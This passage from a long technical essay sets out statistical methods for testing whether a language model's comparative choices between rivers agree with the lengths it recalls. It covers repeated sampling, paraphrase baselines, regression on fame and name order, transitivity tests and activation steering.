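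Asking the comparison questions again would show that the model's choices never change, so *C* is 100 percent. The average *R* depends only on the recalled lengths and is 78.4 percent. The identity then gives an average squared gap of 0.892 − 0.788 = 0.104, or a typical gap of 0.32. An audit with one sample per pair can find too little agreement with few queries, but confirming a match requires sampling each choice repeatedly.

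### Uncertainty in *r* and rivers that recur

In practice *r* is an estimate, although the audit treats it as known. Errors in *r* raise the expected agreement by twice the variance of the estimate, on average, because errors in either direction are positive once squared. For rivers A and B with 20 lengths each, the standard error of 0.094 adds about 1.8 points to an expected agreement of 53.9 percent. With 100 lengths each, it adds about 0.4 points. Calculating *R* from distinct draws removes the bias.

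The simulation should include the remaining uncertainty. Each round can begin by redrawing every river's lengths with replacement and recalculating the expected agreement. If no river appears in more than one pair, the errors in *r* mostly average out and add little to the 3.5 points.

Reusing rivers across pairs is a bigger problem. Suppose the 100 pairs come from only 20 rivers, each used in ten pairs, and the experimenter samples one length per river and uses it in all ten. An unusual length for the Elbe then affects ten results. Each pair shares a river with 18 others, so if results that share a river have an average correlation of 0.05, the variance of the agreement rate rises by a factor of 1 + 18 × 0.05 = 1.9. The standard error becomes 4.8 percentage points, and an agreement rate of 70 percent is now only about 1.7 standard errors below the expected rate.

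The standard error also depends on whether the conclusion is about these 100 pairs or about rivers in general. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. In the audit with separate rivers, the variance per pair is 0.122 from prediction noise and 0.047 from data noise, which add up to a total of 0.169. Prediction noise alone gives the standard error of 3.5 points for these 100 pairs, and the total gives 4.1 points for rivers in general.

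The smaller figure is right for testing whether these pairs show more disagreement than expected, because the expectation takes each pair's own *r* into account. The larger figure applies to the claim that the model would agree with itself 78 percent of the time on similar rivers. Asking about the same rivers more often reduces only the prediction noise.

For general claims, the experimenter can use the bootstrap over whole rivers mentioned earlier. With 20 rivers, each round draws 20 with replacement. The number of times a pair counts is the number of times one river is drawn multiplied by the number of times the other is drawn, so if the Elbe is drawn twice and the Vistula three times, the Elbe–Vistula pair counts six times. If the Elbe is not drawn, all ten of its pairs are left out of that round. Resampling pairs instead of rivers is correct only if every river appears in one pair.

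When a pair is resampled, all its results should stay together. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, do this when they compare the effect of an edit with that of a paraphrase. In each bootstrap round, they draw one set of cases and use it for both, since drawing separate sets would add noise. *R*, *C* and *D* for rivers should likewise come from the same resampled pairs.

### How many samples an audit needs

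An audit's power is the probability that it detects a real effect of a given size. Suppose a model follows its recalled lengths in some of its choices and picks at random in the rest. The table shows how often the audit would find significantly less agreement than 78.4 percent, using a two-sided test at the 5 percent level. These rates hold if *r* is known, no river recurs, and each repeat samples a new choice and new lengths.

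| Choices made at random | Expected agreement | Power, 1 sample per pair | Power, 10 samples per pair | Power, 20 samples per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 15% | 71% | 94% |
| 20% | 72.8% | 39% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 30% | 69.9% | 65% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Even if 30 percent of the model's choices did not depend on its recalled lengths, an audit with one sample per pair would miss the effect about one time in three. A result close to 78 percent is therefore weak evidence against such an effect.

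Wang found a similar benefit from repetition in comparisons between models. On most of the tests he examined, prediction noise was greater than data noise, so averaging several answers per question helped a lot. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models' scores had to differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant if the scores were treated as unrelated. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging over repeated answers reduced the required difference to between 2 and 4 points.

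Repeated samples are more useful for estimating the squared gap than for measuring draw agreement. With 100 choices per pair and 100 lengths per river, the standard error of the gap for rivers A and B was about 0.064. If every pair were like this one and *c* equalled *r*, the estimated squared gap for a single pair would have a standard deviation of roughly √2 × 0.064² = 0.006. The average over 100 pairs that share no rivers would have a standard error of 0.0006. An average squared gap of 0.002, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.045, would then be more than three standard errors above zero. This requires 10,000 choices and 20,000 recalled lengths, compared with 100 choices and 200 lengths for the single-sample audit.

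Simulation is the safest way to estimate power when the design includes ties, refusals or recurring rivers. The experimenter simulates choices influenced by a shortcut of known strength, runs the full analysis on them, and repeats this a thousand times to count how often the analysis detects the shortcut. Repeating the process with the strength set to zero shows whether false alarms are as rare as they should be.

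### Repeating a prompt and rewording it

Jiang and Zhai used rerun agreement to interpret a test of logical reasoning. Each puzzle describes people standing in line with statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob", then asks whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. An equivalent version of each puzzle states some of the facts the other way round ("Bob is behind Amy") and puts them all in a new order. The 1,800 puzzles had lines of 4 to 1,024 people. Jiang and Zhai sent the original prompt twice and the equivalent prompt once.

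| Model | Same prompt twice (%) | Original and equivalent prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 96.4 | 87.9 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 93.7 | 85.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 83.6 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.0 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5-mini, minimal reasoning | 75.1 | 67.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 64.8 | 57.3 |

Qwen3.5-27B's answers differed in 28 percent of puzzles when the prompt was reworded and in 22 percent when the same prompt was repeated. Without the repeats, one might attribute all of the disagreement to the rewording.

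Jiang and Zhai warn that repeating only the original prompt is not enough, because answers to the equivalent prompt may vary more. By the identity, if GPT-5's answers to the equivalent prompt also agreed with each other 93.7 percent of the time, the average squared gap between the two prompts would be 0.937 − 0.857 = 0.08. If they agreed only 85 percent of the time, it would be less than half that, 0.037. GPT-5 was less accurate on the equivalent prompts, so its answers to them could well have been less stable.

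More repeatable answers are not necessarily more consistent across wordings. After Jiang and Zhai trained Qwen3.5-9B with rewards for correct answers, its agreement on repeated prompts rose from 64.8 to 93.7 percent, while its agreement between equivalent prompts rose only from 57.3 to 73.3 percent, widening the gap from 7.5 to 20.4 points. Training could similarly make a model choose the same river more consistently without making that choice agree much more often with the lengths it recalls.

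The size of the rewording matters too. In a separate comparison, Jiang and Zhai changed one part of the prompt at a time.

| Change to the prompt | GPT-4.1 agreement (%) | GPT-5 agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4 | 93.7 |
| Statements reordered | 92.6 | 91.1 |
| 25% of statements reworded | 91.3 | 87.8 |
| 50% reworded | 89.9 | 85.5 |
| 100% reworded | 80.2 | 81.4 |
| 100% reworded and reordered | 79.7 | 81.2 |

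Agreement generally fell as the changes became larger. A model therefore has no single paraphrase baseline, and a baseline measured on light edits would make almost any larger change look important.

### Testing an edit against a paraphrase

*Compared to What?* shows how the choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. Researchers often test a model for bias by changing a patient's gender in a medical question and counting how many answers change. Yang and colleagues did this with 919 diagnosis questions in which gender should not matter. For an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, 14.9 percent of the answers changed. When they kept the gender and paraphrased one sentence, changing about the same number of tokens, 14.1 percent changed. The difference between the two rates could easily be due to chance.

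The result was less clear for a 70-billion-parameter version. Changing the gender altered 7.4 percent of answers and paraphrasing altered 6.0 percent, a small but statistically significant difference. Subtracting the paraphrasing baseline leaves an effect of 1.4 percentage points, about a fifth of the raw figure.

Yang and colleagues also re-examined an earlier study of medical advice, using 100 patient descriptions, three yes or no questions and two Llama models. They edited the descriptions in four ways, by swapping the patient's gender, removing it, making the language more uncertain or making it more colourful. They measured the change in five ways, which gave 120 tests comparing the edits with matched paraphrases. Only five tests were significant after correction for the number of tests, and all five involved colourful language and the smaller model. With only 100 descriptions, the tests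 could have missed small effects.

The same study also compared the edits with rerun variation by sampling every prompt ten times. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers more than repeating the prompt did. Only two of those 14 also exceeded the paraphrase baseline on any of the five measures. A study that controlled only for sampling would therefore have reported many more effects. However, the two comparisons used different statistics, and the paraphrase test was more demanding in other ways, so the choice of baseline may not explain the whole difference.

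The method can still detect a strong effect. When Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male, the smaller Llama model changed its answer in 87 percent of cases, 84 percentage points more than after a paraphrase. A study of rivers could easily add a similar check by stating new lengths in the prompt that reverse the order. The model's choice should then change far more often than after a rewording.

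Measures based on probabilities were much more powerful than counts of changed answers. A count usually misses a fall in the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85. Yang and colleagues therefore calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence for each question, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical, 1 when they have no answers in common, and about 0.02 for this shift. In simulations with moderate effects, the divergence reliably detected changes, while counts detected the same changes at a rate barely above their false-alarm rate. The squared gap has the same advantage because it also uses the probabilities for each pair.

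However, both measures ignore the direction of a change. In professional biographies, changing the subject's gender to female lowered Qwen3-32B's log-odds of answering "professor" rather than "nurse" by about 0.5, but the share of answers that changed was only 0.7 percentage points higher than with a paraphrase. Averaging the signed changes can detect a small shift in one direction that may otherwise be hard to see among larger random changes. For rivers, a signed average is a better test when the experimenter suspects a particular shortcut, such as fame.

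### A paraphrase baseline for rivers

Matching the size of a rewording is harder when comparing lengths with choices. Yang and colleagues could paraphrase as many tokens as the gender edit changed, but here one question is about a single river's length and the other is about which of two rivers is longer. The experimenter can instead measure how much rewording changes each kind of answer, then check whether lengths and choices disagree by more than rewording alone changes them.

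The rerun identity can do this if we instead take each pair of recalled orders from two different wordings of the length question, and each pair of choices from two different wordings of the comparison. Suppose that for one pair of rivers, *r* is 0.74 under one wording and 0.54 under another, while *c* is 0.95 and 0.85.

| Quantity | Same wording | Different wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of recalled orders | 0.559 | 0.519 |
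| Agreement of choices | 0.825 | 0.815 |
| Average of the two | 0.692 | 0.667 |
| Draw agreement | 0.612 | 0.612 |
| Squared gap | 0.080 | 0.055 |

Using the same wording twice controls only for sampling and gives a squared gap of 0.080. Using different wordings also controls for rewording and gives 0.055. In this example, ordinary sensitivity to wording accounts for about a third of the squared gap that remains after controlling for sampling.

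Two wordings are too few for a reliable estimate, so the experimenter should use perhaps ten and compare every pair. The wordings must also ask for the same quantity. As Yang and colleagues note, a paraphrase that changes the meaning makes the baseline too large. This can hide a real effect.

### Tolerating noise in forecasts

Research on forecasts handles noise with a fixed tolerance. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked models for the probabilities of related events in separate queries. One check tests whether the probabilities that an event will and will not happen add up to one. They argue that a small discrepancy is not a reason to reject a forecaster, since it might give a candidate a 48 percent chance of winning in one run and 50 percent in the next.

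One measure of inconsistency is based on a hypothetical forecaster that simulates the future many times and reports how often each event occurs. Its answers would vary by chance, so the measure is how many standard deviations a set of forecasts lies from a consistent set, scaled so that the result does not depend on the number of simulations. Another measure is the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. Under both measures, forecasts count as a violation if they are at least as inconsistent as forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 for two events whose probabilities should add up to one.

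The same discrepancy matters more when probabilities are near 0 or 1. Forecasts for an event and its complement should sum to one. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 miss that total by 0.1, as do forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01, but the guaranteed profit from betting against the second pair is more than five times as large. Gaps between *c* and *r* need similar scaling. With 100 sampled choices and *r* known, a gap of 0.10 is two standard errors when *r* is 0.50 and about seven when *r* is 0.98.

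The tolerance is the same for every model, so it does not reflect how much a particular model's answers vary. A model whose forecasts differ by 15 points between runs would often fail the check even if its average forecasts were consistent, while a model whose forecasts barely vary could pass with a permanent discrepancy of 5 points.

The results also include a check close to a paraphrase baseline, which tests whether two wordings of the same question get the same probability. On questions from forecasting websites, OpenAI's o1-mini failed the check on opposite events 58 percent of the time by the trading measure, and the paraphrase check 56 percent of the time. On questions generated from news articles, the figures were 52 and 53 percent. The similar rates suggest that much of the failure on opposite events could come from the change of wording rather than from any special difficulty with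 negation, although Paleka and colleagues treat the two as separate kinds of inconsistency.

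## Testing what causes the disagreement that remains

A gap between *c* and *r* may remain after the experimenter has allowed for sampling and rewording. A shortcut could explain it, but a model that recalls both lengths and compares them can also produce a gap. It might compare internal estimates that are steadier than the lengths it states, or recall different lengths when both names appear together. The experimenter can test these explanations because they predict different results.

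### Four explanations and their predictions

| What the model does | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Draws one length for each river and compares them | *c* equals *r* |
| Averages several internal estimates for each river and compares the averages | *c* is usually further from one half than *r*, and sometimes on the other side of it |
| Recalls different lengths in the comparison prompt | A river that seems longer in that prompt gains against all its partners, whatever its fame |
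| Uses a shortcut | Among pairs with the same *r*, *c* changes with fame or the order of the names |

These predictions are an analysis based on the definitions of *r* and *c*, and no published experiment has yet confirmed them for recalled lengths.

Averaging makes choices more decisive because it reduces the spread. If the recalled lengths are normally distributed and the model averages *k* independent estimates for each river, then

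*c* = Φ(√*k* × Φ⁻¹(*r*))

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. With *r* = 0.64, averaging four estimates gives *c* = 0.76 and averaging 16 gives 0.92. The model doesn't have to calculate an average literally. Any internal estimate that varies less than the stated lengths would have a similar effect.

Averaging can also reverse the order when a distribution is skewed. Suppose a model recalls river A as 900 km (60%) or 1,500 km (40%), and river B always as 1,000 km. A is longer in 40% of single draws, so *r* = 0.40. The average of two draws for A is above 1,000 km unless both are 900 km, so A is longer with probability 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. With four draws, the probability rises to 0.87. Pairs like this are the most useful for distinguishing averaging from single draws, because the two predict opposite majority choices.

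Indirect evidence suggests that a prompt can change the values a model recalls. Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, asked four models for quantities such as a place's area or a person's birth year. Each prompt gave answered examples about other entities before the question. After allowing for the true answer, the models' numbers tended to be higher when the example answers were higher. This tendency grew with the number of examples and was stronger in the smaller models. A river comparison usually contains no written numbers, so it is less clear whether recalling the Elbe's length would shift the length recalled for the Vistula.

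If one river's name changed the length the model recalls for the other, the result could look like a preference for one position. These models process text from left to right, so the first name can affect the internal representation of the second, but not the reverse. Swapping the names would then change which river's length shifts. An order effect is therefore good evidence that *r* does not fully determine the choice, but weaker evidence that the model did not use the lengths.

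### A regression for the choices

A regression can test several of these predictions at once. The one below is a proposal:

log-odds of *c* = *a* + *b* × log-odds of *r* + *f* × fame + *o* × order

The log-odds of a probability *p* are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). Fame is the logarithm of A's page views minus the logarithm of B's, and order is +½ when the prompt lists A first and −½ when it lists B first. If the experimenter assigns the labels A and B at random, *a* should be close to zero.

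| Coefficient | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| *b* | 1, with *f* and *o* at zero | The choices fit independent draws |
| *b* | Above 1 | The choices are more decisive than independent draws, as averaging would make them |
| *b* | Between 0 and 1 | The choices follow the recalled lengths weakly, or *r* contains error |
| *b* | 0 | The choices do not depend on *r* once we allow for the cues |
| *f* | Above 0 | The model favours the more famous river at a given *r* |
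| *o* | Above 0 | The model favours the river listed first at a given *r* |

Suppose *b* is 1.5, *f* is 0.4 and *o* is 0.6. For a pair with *r* = 0.64, the recalled lengths alone would give *c* = 0.70. If A has 7.4 times as many page views as B, the fame term is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, which raises *c* to 0.84. Listing A first raises it to 0.88, and listing B first lowers it to 0.80.

Temperature changes the coefficients too. If the choice depends on one token, sampling it at a temperature of 0.5 instead of 1 doubles every coefficient, so a *b* of 2 could come from the temperature alone. The ratio *f*/*b* stays the same, so it is better for comparing models. In the example, it is about 0.27, so one unit of fame has the same effect as 0.27 units of log-odds of *r*.

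The regression is easier to fit to the individual choices than to an estimated *c*, because the log-odds of *c* are infinite when the model always names the same river. The measured *r* can also be 0 or 1, so the experimenter can limit it to between, say, 0.01 and 0.99, then check that other limits give similar coefficients. The uncertainty should come from a bootstrap over whole rivers, for the same reason as before.

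In the closest published analysis, Sasaki and colleagues predicted a model's preference between two written quantities from their true difference and various cues. They calculated how much of the variance the cues could explain after accounting for the true difference. For Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths, which number was larger and which unit was larger together explained 44 percent of the remaining variance over all comparisons and 70 percent on close ones.

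Their results also show that the form of a cue matters. On close comparisons, the sizes of the differences in number and unit explained only 6 percent of the variance in the model's preferences, far less than the two cues described earlier, which used only the directions of those differences. A small coefficient for one form of a cue therefore does not rule out an effect of the other, so a study of rivers should test fame both as a difference in page views and as an indicator of which river is more famous.

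### How error in *r* creates false shortcuts

Sasaki and colleagues knew the true quantities exactly because they wrote them in the prompt. With recalled lengths, the experimenter has only an estimate of *r*, and errors in that estimate can make a shortcut look stronger than it is.

Famous rivers are often long, and the model will often recall them as long. Fame therefore carries some information about the true *r*. When the measured *r* is noisy, the regression gives it too little weight and uses fame to make up part of the difference. In a linear regression with random error in one input,

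estimated *b* = λ*b*

estimated *f* = *f* + (1 − λ)*bg*

where *g* is the average rise in the log-odds of *r* for each unit of fame. Among pairs with the same difference in fame, λ is the share of the variance in the measured log-odds that is real.

Suppose a model's choices match its recalled lengths exactly, so that *b* = 1 and *f* = 0. Let *g* be 0.5 and the real variance be 1. Suppose also that every pair has about the same sampling error as rivers A and B from the scoring example, where *r* was 0.64. The regression then gives these results.

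| How *r* was measured | Error variance | Estimated *b* | Estimated *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 draws per river | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| 20 draws per river | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| 100 draws from a single wording that adds an error variance of 1 | 1.03 | 0.49 | 0.25 |

A coefficient of 0.25 would move *c* from 0.50 to 0.68 if A had 20 times as many page views as B, yet this model does not use fame. More draws from the same wording would barely reduce the error, because nearly all of it comes from the wording.

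Error in *r* doesn't create a false order effect, because the experimenter sets the order independently of *r*. But the error still lowers *b*, so comparing *o* with *b* exaggerates the importance of order, as Lehmann and colleagues warned about their risk ratios.

Splitting the recalled lengths into two halves can correct for much of the error. The experimenter calculates *r* separately for each half, predicts one half's log-odds from the other half's log-odds and the cues, and uses the predictions in the main regression. Random errors in the two halves are independent, so they no longer bias *b* towards zero. Using different question wordings in each half also corrects for the effects of particular wordings, as long as the direct questions do not all share the same bias.

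To check whether error in *r* explains the fame effect, the experimenter can simulate choices by comparing draws from one half of the lengths, calculate *r* from the other half, and fit the same regression. Any fame effect in the simulated choices must come from error in *r* or the form of the regression. If the simulation gives *f* = 0.07 and the real choices give 0.40, error in *r* explains only a small part of the effect.

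These corrections cannot recover lengths that the model recalls only in the comparison prompt. If the model recalls greater lengths for famous rivers in comparison prompts than in answer to direct questions, *f* will be positive even though the model compares lengths. It is hard to distinguish this from a fame shortcut using the model's outputs alone.

### What circular choices show

Choices among three or more rivers provide another test. A model that compares one fixed number per river cannot choose A over B, B over C and C over A. If its majority choices form such a cycle, the model is not comparing one fixed number per river, but it is not necessarily using a shortcut.

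Independent recall can produce a cycle on its own, as it did for the three rivers that each beat the next in five of nine pairs of draws. The cycle appears only when the model compares separate draws. All three rivers had a mean of 850 km, so comparing means would tie them, and comparing medians would rank them in a clear order.

By a known result in probability theory, the three probabilities around such a cycle cannot all exceed about 0.618 if the three random quantities are independent. So a model that chooses A over B, B over C and C over A 90 percent of the time each cannot be comparing independent draws from one recall distribution per river. It could still be using the lengths, for example by working out which river in each pair is probably longer and nearly always naming that one.

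One answer per pair is not enough to detect a majority cycle. In the three-river example, the choices form a cycle in (5/9)³ + (4/9)³ = 26 percent of runs, compared with 25 percent if the model chose at random. The experimenter has to repeat each comparison to tell a majority cycle from random choice.

Failing to find a cycle is weak evidence that none exists. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) proposes a test whose null hypothesis is that weak stochastic transitivity fails somewhere, so rejecting the null is evidence that it holds. Weak stochastic transitivity means that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time.

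If river A beats B, B beats C and A beats C in 60 of 100 choices each, Toyoda's statistic is 4.03, just below the 4.23 needed to support transitivity at the 5 percent level. With 61 wins in each pair, it rises to 4.88, which is enough. The test can therefore need more than 100 choices per pair to support transitivity, even when three rivers have a clear order in the sample.

### Whether more items make choices more consistent

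In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) counted the circular choices language models made in two tasks, prioritizing homeless households for services and prioritizing emergency patients. They used a coefficient of consistency, ζ, which is 1 when no three choices form a circle and 0 when the number of such circles is as high as possible.

In simulations with the Bradley–Terry model, ζ rose as the number of people grew, but with the real cases it levelled off near a floor. This happens when the share of circular triples stays constant. If that share is 5 percent, ζ is 0.90 for five items and 0.81 for 51, and approaches 0.80 as the set grows. The formula can therefore lower ζ slightly as items are added, even if the rate of circular choices doesn't rise.

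Rankings from separate runs did agree more closely as the sets grew, so stability between runs and consistency within a run are different properties. Llama was the most consistent within a run, while Qwen's rankings were the most stable between runs. Pokharel and colleagues illustrate the difference with a method that picks a random order and uses it for every choice in a run. Its choices are always consistent within a run, but its ranking changes between runs.

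For rivers, adding more pairs will make the estimate more precise but may not remove the circular choices. The experimenter can simulate choices to find the rate of circular choices that *r* predicts, then compare it with the observed rate. This does not require comparing every pair. With 100 rivers, a random fifth of the pairs would be about 990 comparisons, which would include all three pairs for about 1,290 of the 161,700 triples. Pokharel and colleagues show that the circular share among such complete triples is an unbiased estimate of the overall share.

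Priority for housing has no recorded value for a model to recall, so the levelling-off may not occur with river lengths. The levelling-off is still a reason to measure the effect of set size rather than assume that a larger set will look more consistent.

### When some rivers have a wider spread

Strong stochastic transitivity is a more demanding rule. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two probabilities:

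*p*(A beats C) ≥ max(*p*(A beats B), *p*(B beats C))

A model that recalls some rivers precisely and others vaguely can break this rule even when it compares lengths well, though the rule seems reasonable because A should have a larger advantage over C than over B. Suppose the model's recall distributions are normal.

| River | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,060 km | 10 km |
| B | 1,040 km | 10 km |
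| C | 1,030 km | 200 km |

The probability that the first river is longer than the second is Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and μ and σ² are the mean and variance of each river's recalled length.

- A beats B with probability Φ(20/14.1) = 0.92.
- B beats C with probability Φ(10/200.2) = 0.52.
- A beats C with probability Φ(30/200.2) = 0.56.

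The rule requires A to beat C at least 92 percent of the time, so the shortfall is 36 percentage points, all of it due to C's wide spread. The majority choices are still transitive, because when the distributions are normal, the river with the larger mean always wins more than half the time.

This matters for *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026), which found such violations in factual comparisons. The study asked seven open models to compare pairs of US cities by population and pairs of isotopes by half-life, with 50 items in each set, and also tested jokes and moral dilemmas. It presented every pair several times under four prompt wordings and in both orders.

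Chawla and colleagues ranked the items by average win rate and calculated the average shortfall from strong stochastic transitivity over all triples. They then estimated how large this shortfall would be if each win probability depended only on the gap between the two items' average win rates and never fell as the gap grew. They simulated 1,000 sets of choices under this assumption and rejected it for nearly every combination of model and task. Violations remained when they analysed each combination of wording and order separately, so pooling the prompts cannot explain them.

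They conclude that no single ordering with independent, identically distributed noise can explain the choices. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) describes the usual form of such models. Each item has one score, and every score receives noise from the same distribution, so the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their scores. Rivers A, B and C do not meet this condition on the noise, so with enough choices the test would reject the single noisy ordering even for a model that simply recalls and compares.

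The simulated recall-then-compare baseline described earlier avoids this problem because it keeps each river's own spread. If the real choices have a larger shortfall than the simulated ones, unequal spread does not fully explain the real choices' shortfall.

### Several orderings or several recalled values

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model's choices come from a mixture of orderings. In their model, each choice first selects ordering *k* with probability π*ₖ*. The probability that A wins under that ordering is

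α*ₖ*/2 + (1 − α*ₖ*) / (1 + exp(θᵦ*ₖ* − θₐ*ₖ*))

where θₐ*ₖ* and θᵦ*ₖ* are the two items' scores and α*ₖ* is the chance of a coin toss. The effective number of orderings takes their weights into account, so two equal orderings count as 2.00, while a split of 90 to 10 counts as 1.38.

The table shows this number for six of the models, along with how much the average shortfall exceeds the one in the simulations. This excess is the median over the eight combinations of wording and order.

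| Model | Cities, excess shortfall | Cities, orderings | Half-lives, excess shortfall | Half-lives, orderings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.017 | 2.99 | 0.021 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.017 | 2.18 | 0.019 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.024 | 1.00 | 0.041 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.011 | 1.00 | 0.031 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.063 | 4.86 | 0.077 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.030 | 3.03 | 0.055 | 4.48 |

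The seventh model, Qwen 3.6 35B, came close to a single ordering on cities, with an excess of 0.0002 and 1.11 orderings. The estimate of 2.97 orderings for half-lives is unreliable because the fitting procedure did not converge well.

Having more than one ordering can explain some of the violations, but not all. Both Gemma models have a single ordering on both tasks and still show an excess shortfall. OLMo 3 7B, also with a single ordering, has the largest excess in the table on half-lives. Unequal spread could account for these cases, but Chawla and colleagues did not ask the models for populations or half-lives, so their data cannot be used to test this. The largest counts of orderings are also uncertain, because the method allowed at most five and recovered them less well from artificial data that had five.

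They tested the mixture by predicting choices on pairs left out of the fitting. It usually did at least as well as a single ordering, with clear gains on half-lives but little or none on city populations. The evidence for several orderings is therefore weaker for city populations, which are the closer parallel to river lengths.

Individual errors may be more informative than the counts. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver, the 19th largest US city, 41st in its main ordering but third in two others with a combined weight of 41 percent. Nearly 14 percent of triples that included Denver broke strong stochastic transitivity, compared with an average of 5.7 percent. Chawla and colleagues describe this as structured confusion about particular items.

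A recall distribution with two clusters could produce the same pattern. The model may sometimes recall the population of Denver's metropolitan area, about three million, and sometimes a much smaller figure. Three million would put Denver near the top of a list of populations within city limits. Because the model reasons before answering, it may sample a population in its reasoning and then use it in the comparison. Asking the model for Denver's population 100 times would show whether the clusters exist.

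Suppose two cities each have two clusters of recalled values. If the model uses a mixture of orderings, one based on metropolitan figures for every city and another on figures within city limits, it always compares like with like. If it recalls each city's figure independently, it also compares one city's metropolitan figure with the other's city-limits figure. Pooling the wordings caused a similar mismatch for the Elbe and the Vistula. Chawla and colleagues warn that their method cannot separate several orderings from noise correlated across comparisons.

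### Changing a length inside the model

The tests so far compare only outputs, so they cannot show directly whether the model's choice depends on the same information as the length it states. With an open model, an experimenter can change that information inside the model and see whether both answers change.

El-Shangiti and colleagues did half of this when they pushed the second person's representation along a direction that tracks birth year. They found the direction, *v*, by training a linear model to predict birth years from the activations. They then changed the activation *h* at the last token of the person's name in the comparison question:

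new *h* = *h* + α × *v*/‖*v*‖

The size of α sets the strength of the push. The count of changed answers includes changes in either direction, so some of them could come from the push disrupting the model. A stricter test would check that pushing a person's birth year later makes the model less likely to say that the person was born first, and that a stronger push has a larger effect.

The push worked only in about the first half of the layers, the successive stages of the model's computation. In Qwen2.5 7B, the effect disappeared at around layer 16. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) offers a likely reason, based on how the same model compares two written numbers. At layer 14, one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, copied the size of the first number to the position of the second. Groups of neurons in layers 14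 and 15 then computed which was larger. Changing a number's representation after this step would be too late to affect the comparison.

Hindupur and colleagues also showed that a choice can change without the stated number changing. They took activations from a prompt that compared 60 and 10 and inserted them into one that compared 3 and 10. When the insertion worked, the model answered 3, not 60. It had evidently computed that the first number was larger and then copied the number in that position of the prompt. The model had nothing to recall here, but the result shows that changing only the comparison step can look like a change in a remembered value.

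Where to make the change therefore matters. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) moved activations between factual prompts in four models. Information about the entity was available at the entity's token in early layers, but it controlled the answer at the final token only in much later layers. For rivers, this suggests changing the activation at the river's name in an early layer, in the same way for the length question and the comparison. A change at the end of the prompt might affect only the answer formed there.

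A push can also change more than the experimenter intended. Takagi and colleagues found that a direction trained on one attribute often predicts another. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions for area carried considerable information about population, even after allowing for the link between the two in the real data. The directions for population carried less information about area. A push that makes a river seem longer might also make it seem more famous, and that could change the model's choice.

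Editing the model's parameters can also change a stored fact, but a failed edit is hard to interpret. In an example from *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026), several editing methods all changed the model's direct answer about LeBron James's current team, but they differed widely on related questions whose answers should also have changed. If an edit changes the stated length of the Elbe but not the comparison, the model may be using a shortcut, or the edit may have affected only the direct question.

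A fuller test would make one change and measure both the stated lengths and the choices before and after it. El-Shangiti and colleagues recorded only the comparisons, and Hindupur and colleagues studied numbers that were already in the prompt. The fuller test could produce the following results.

| Stated lengths | Choices | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Change as *r* predicts | Both answers use the changed information |
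| Change | Stay the same | The choice relies on something else, or the change did not reach the comparison |
| Stay the same | Change | The change affected the comparison step or another cue |
| Stay the same | Stay the same | The change was too weak or in the wrong place |

For example, in the pair from the regression, the model recalls A as 700 km (60%) or 1,000 km (40%), and B as 800 km (60%) or 650 km (40%). If a push lowers every recalled length for A by 100 km, *r* falls from 0.64 to 0.40. With *b* = 1.5, the regression predicts that *c* will fall from 0.88 to 0.62 when A comes first. The model should still choose A most of the time, because fame and order favour it. If it chose by fame and order alone, *c* would stay at 0.88.

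The experimenter should also apply a push of the same size in a random direction, and ask questions whose answers should not change, such as which river is more famous. If the answers about fame also change, the test has not isolated length.

If a model guesses lengths from fame and also chooses by fame, changing the length while fame stays fixed can reveal this, but checking whether its outputs agree cannot. Repeating the change in small steps would also show how *c* varies with *r* for a single pair, with the same names in the same order. The slope would estimate *b* without relying on differences in fame between rivers, although the experimenter would still have to measure *r* accurately at each step.
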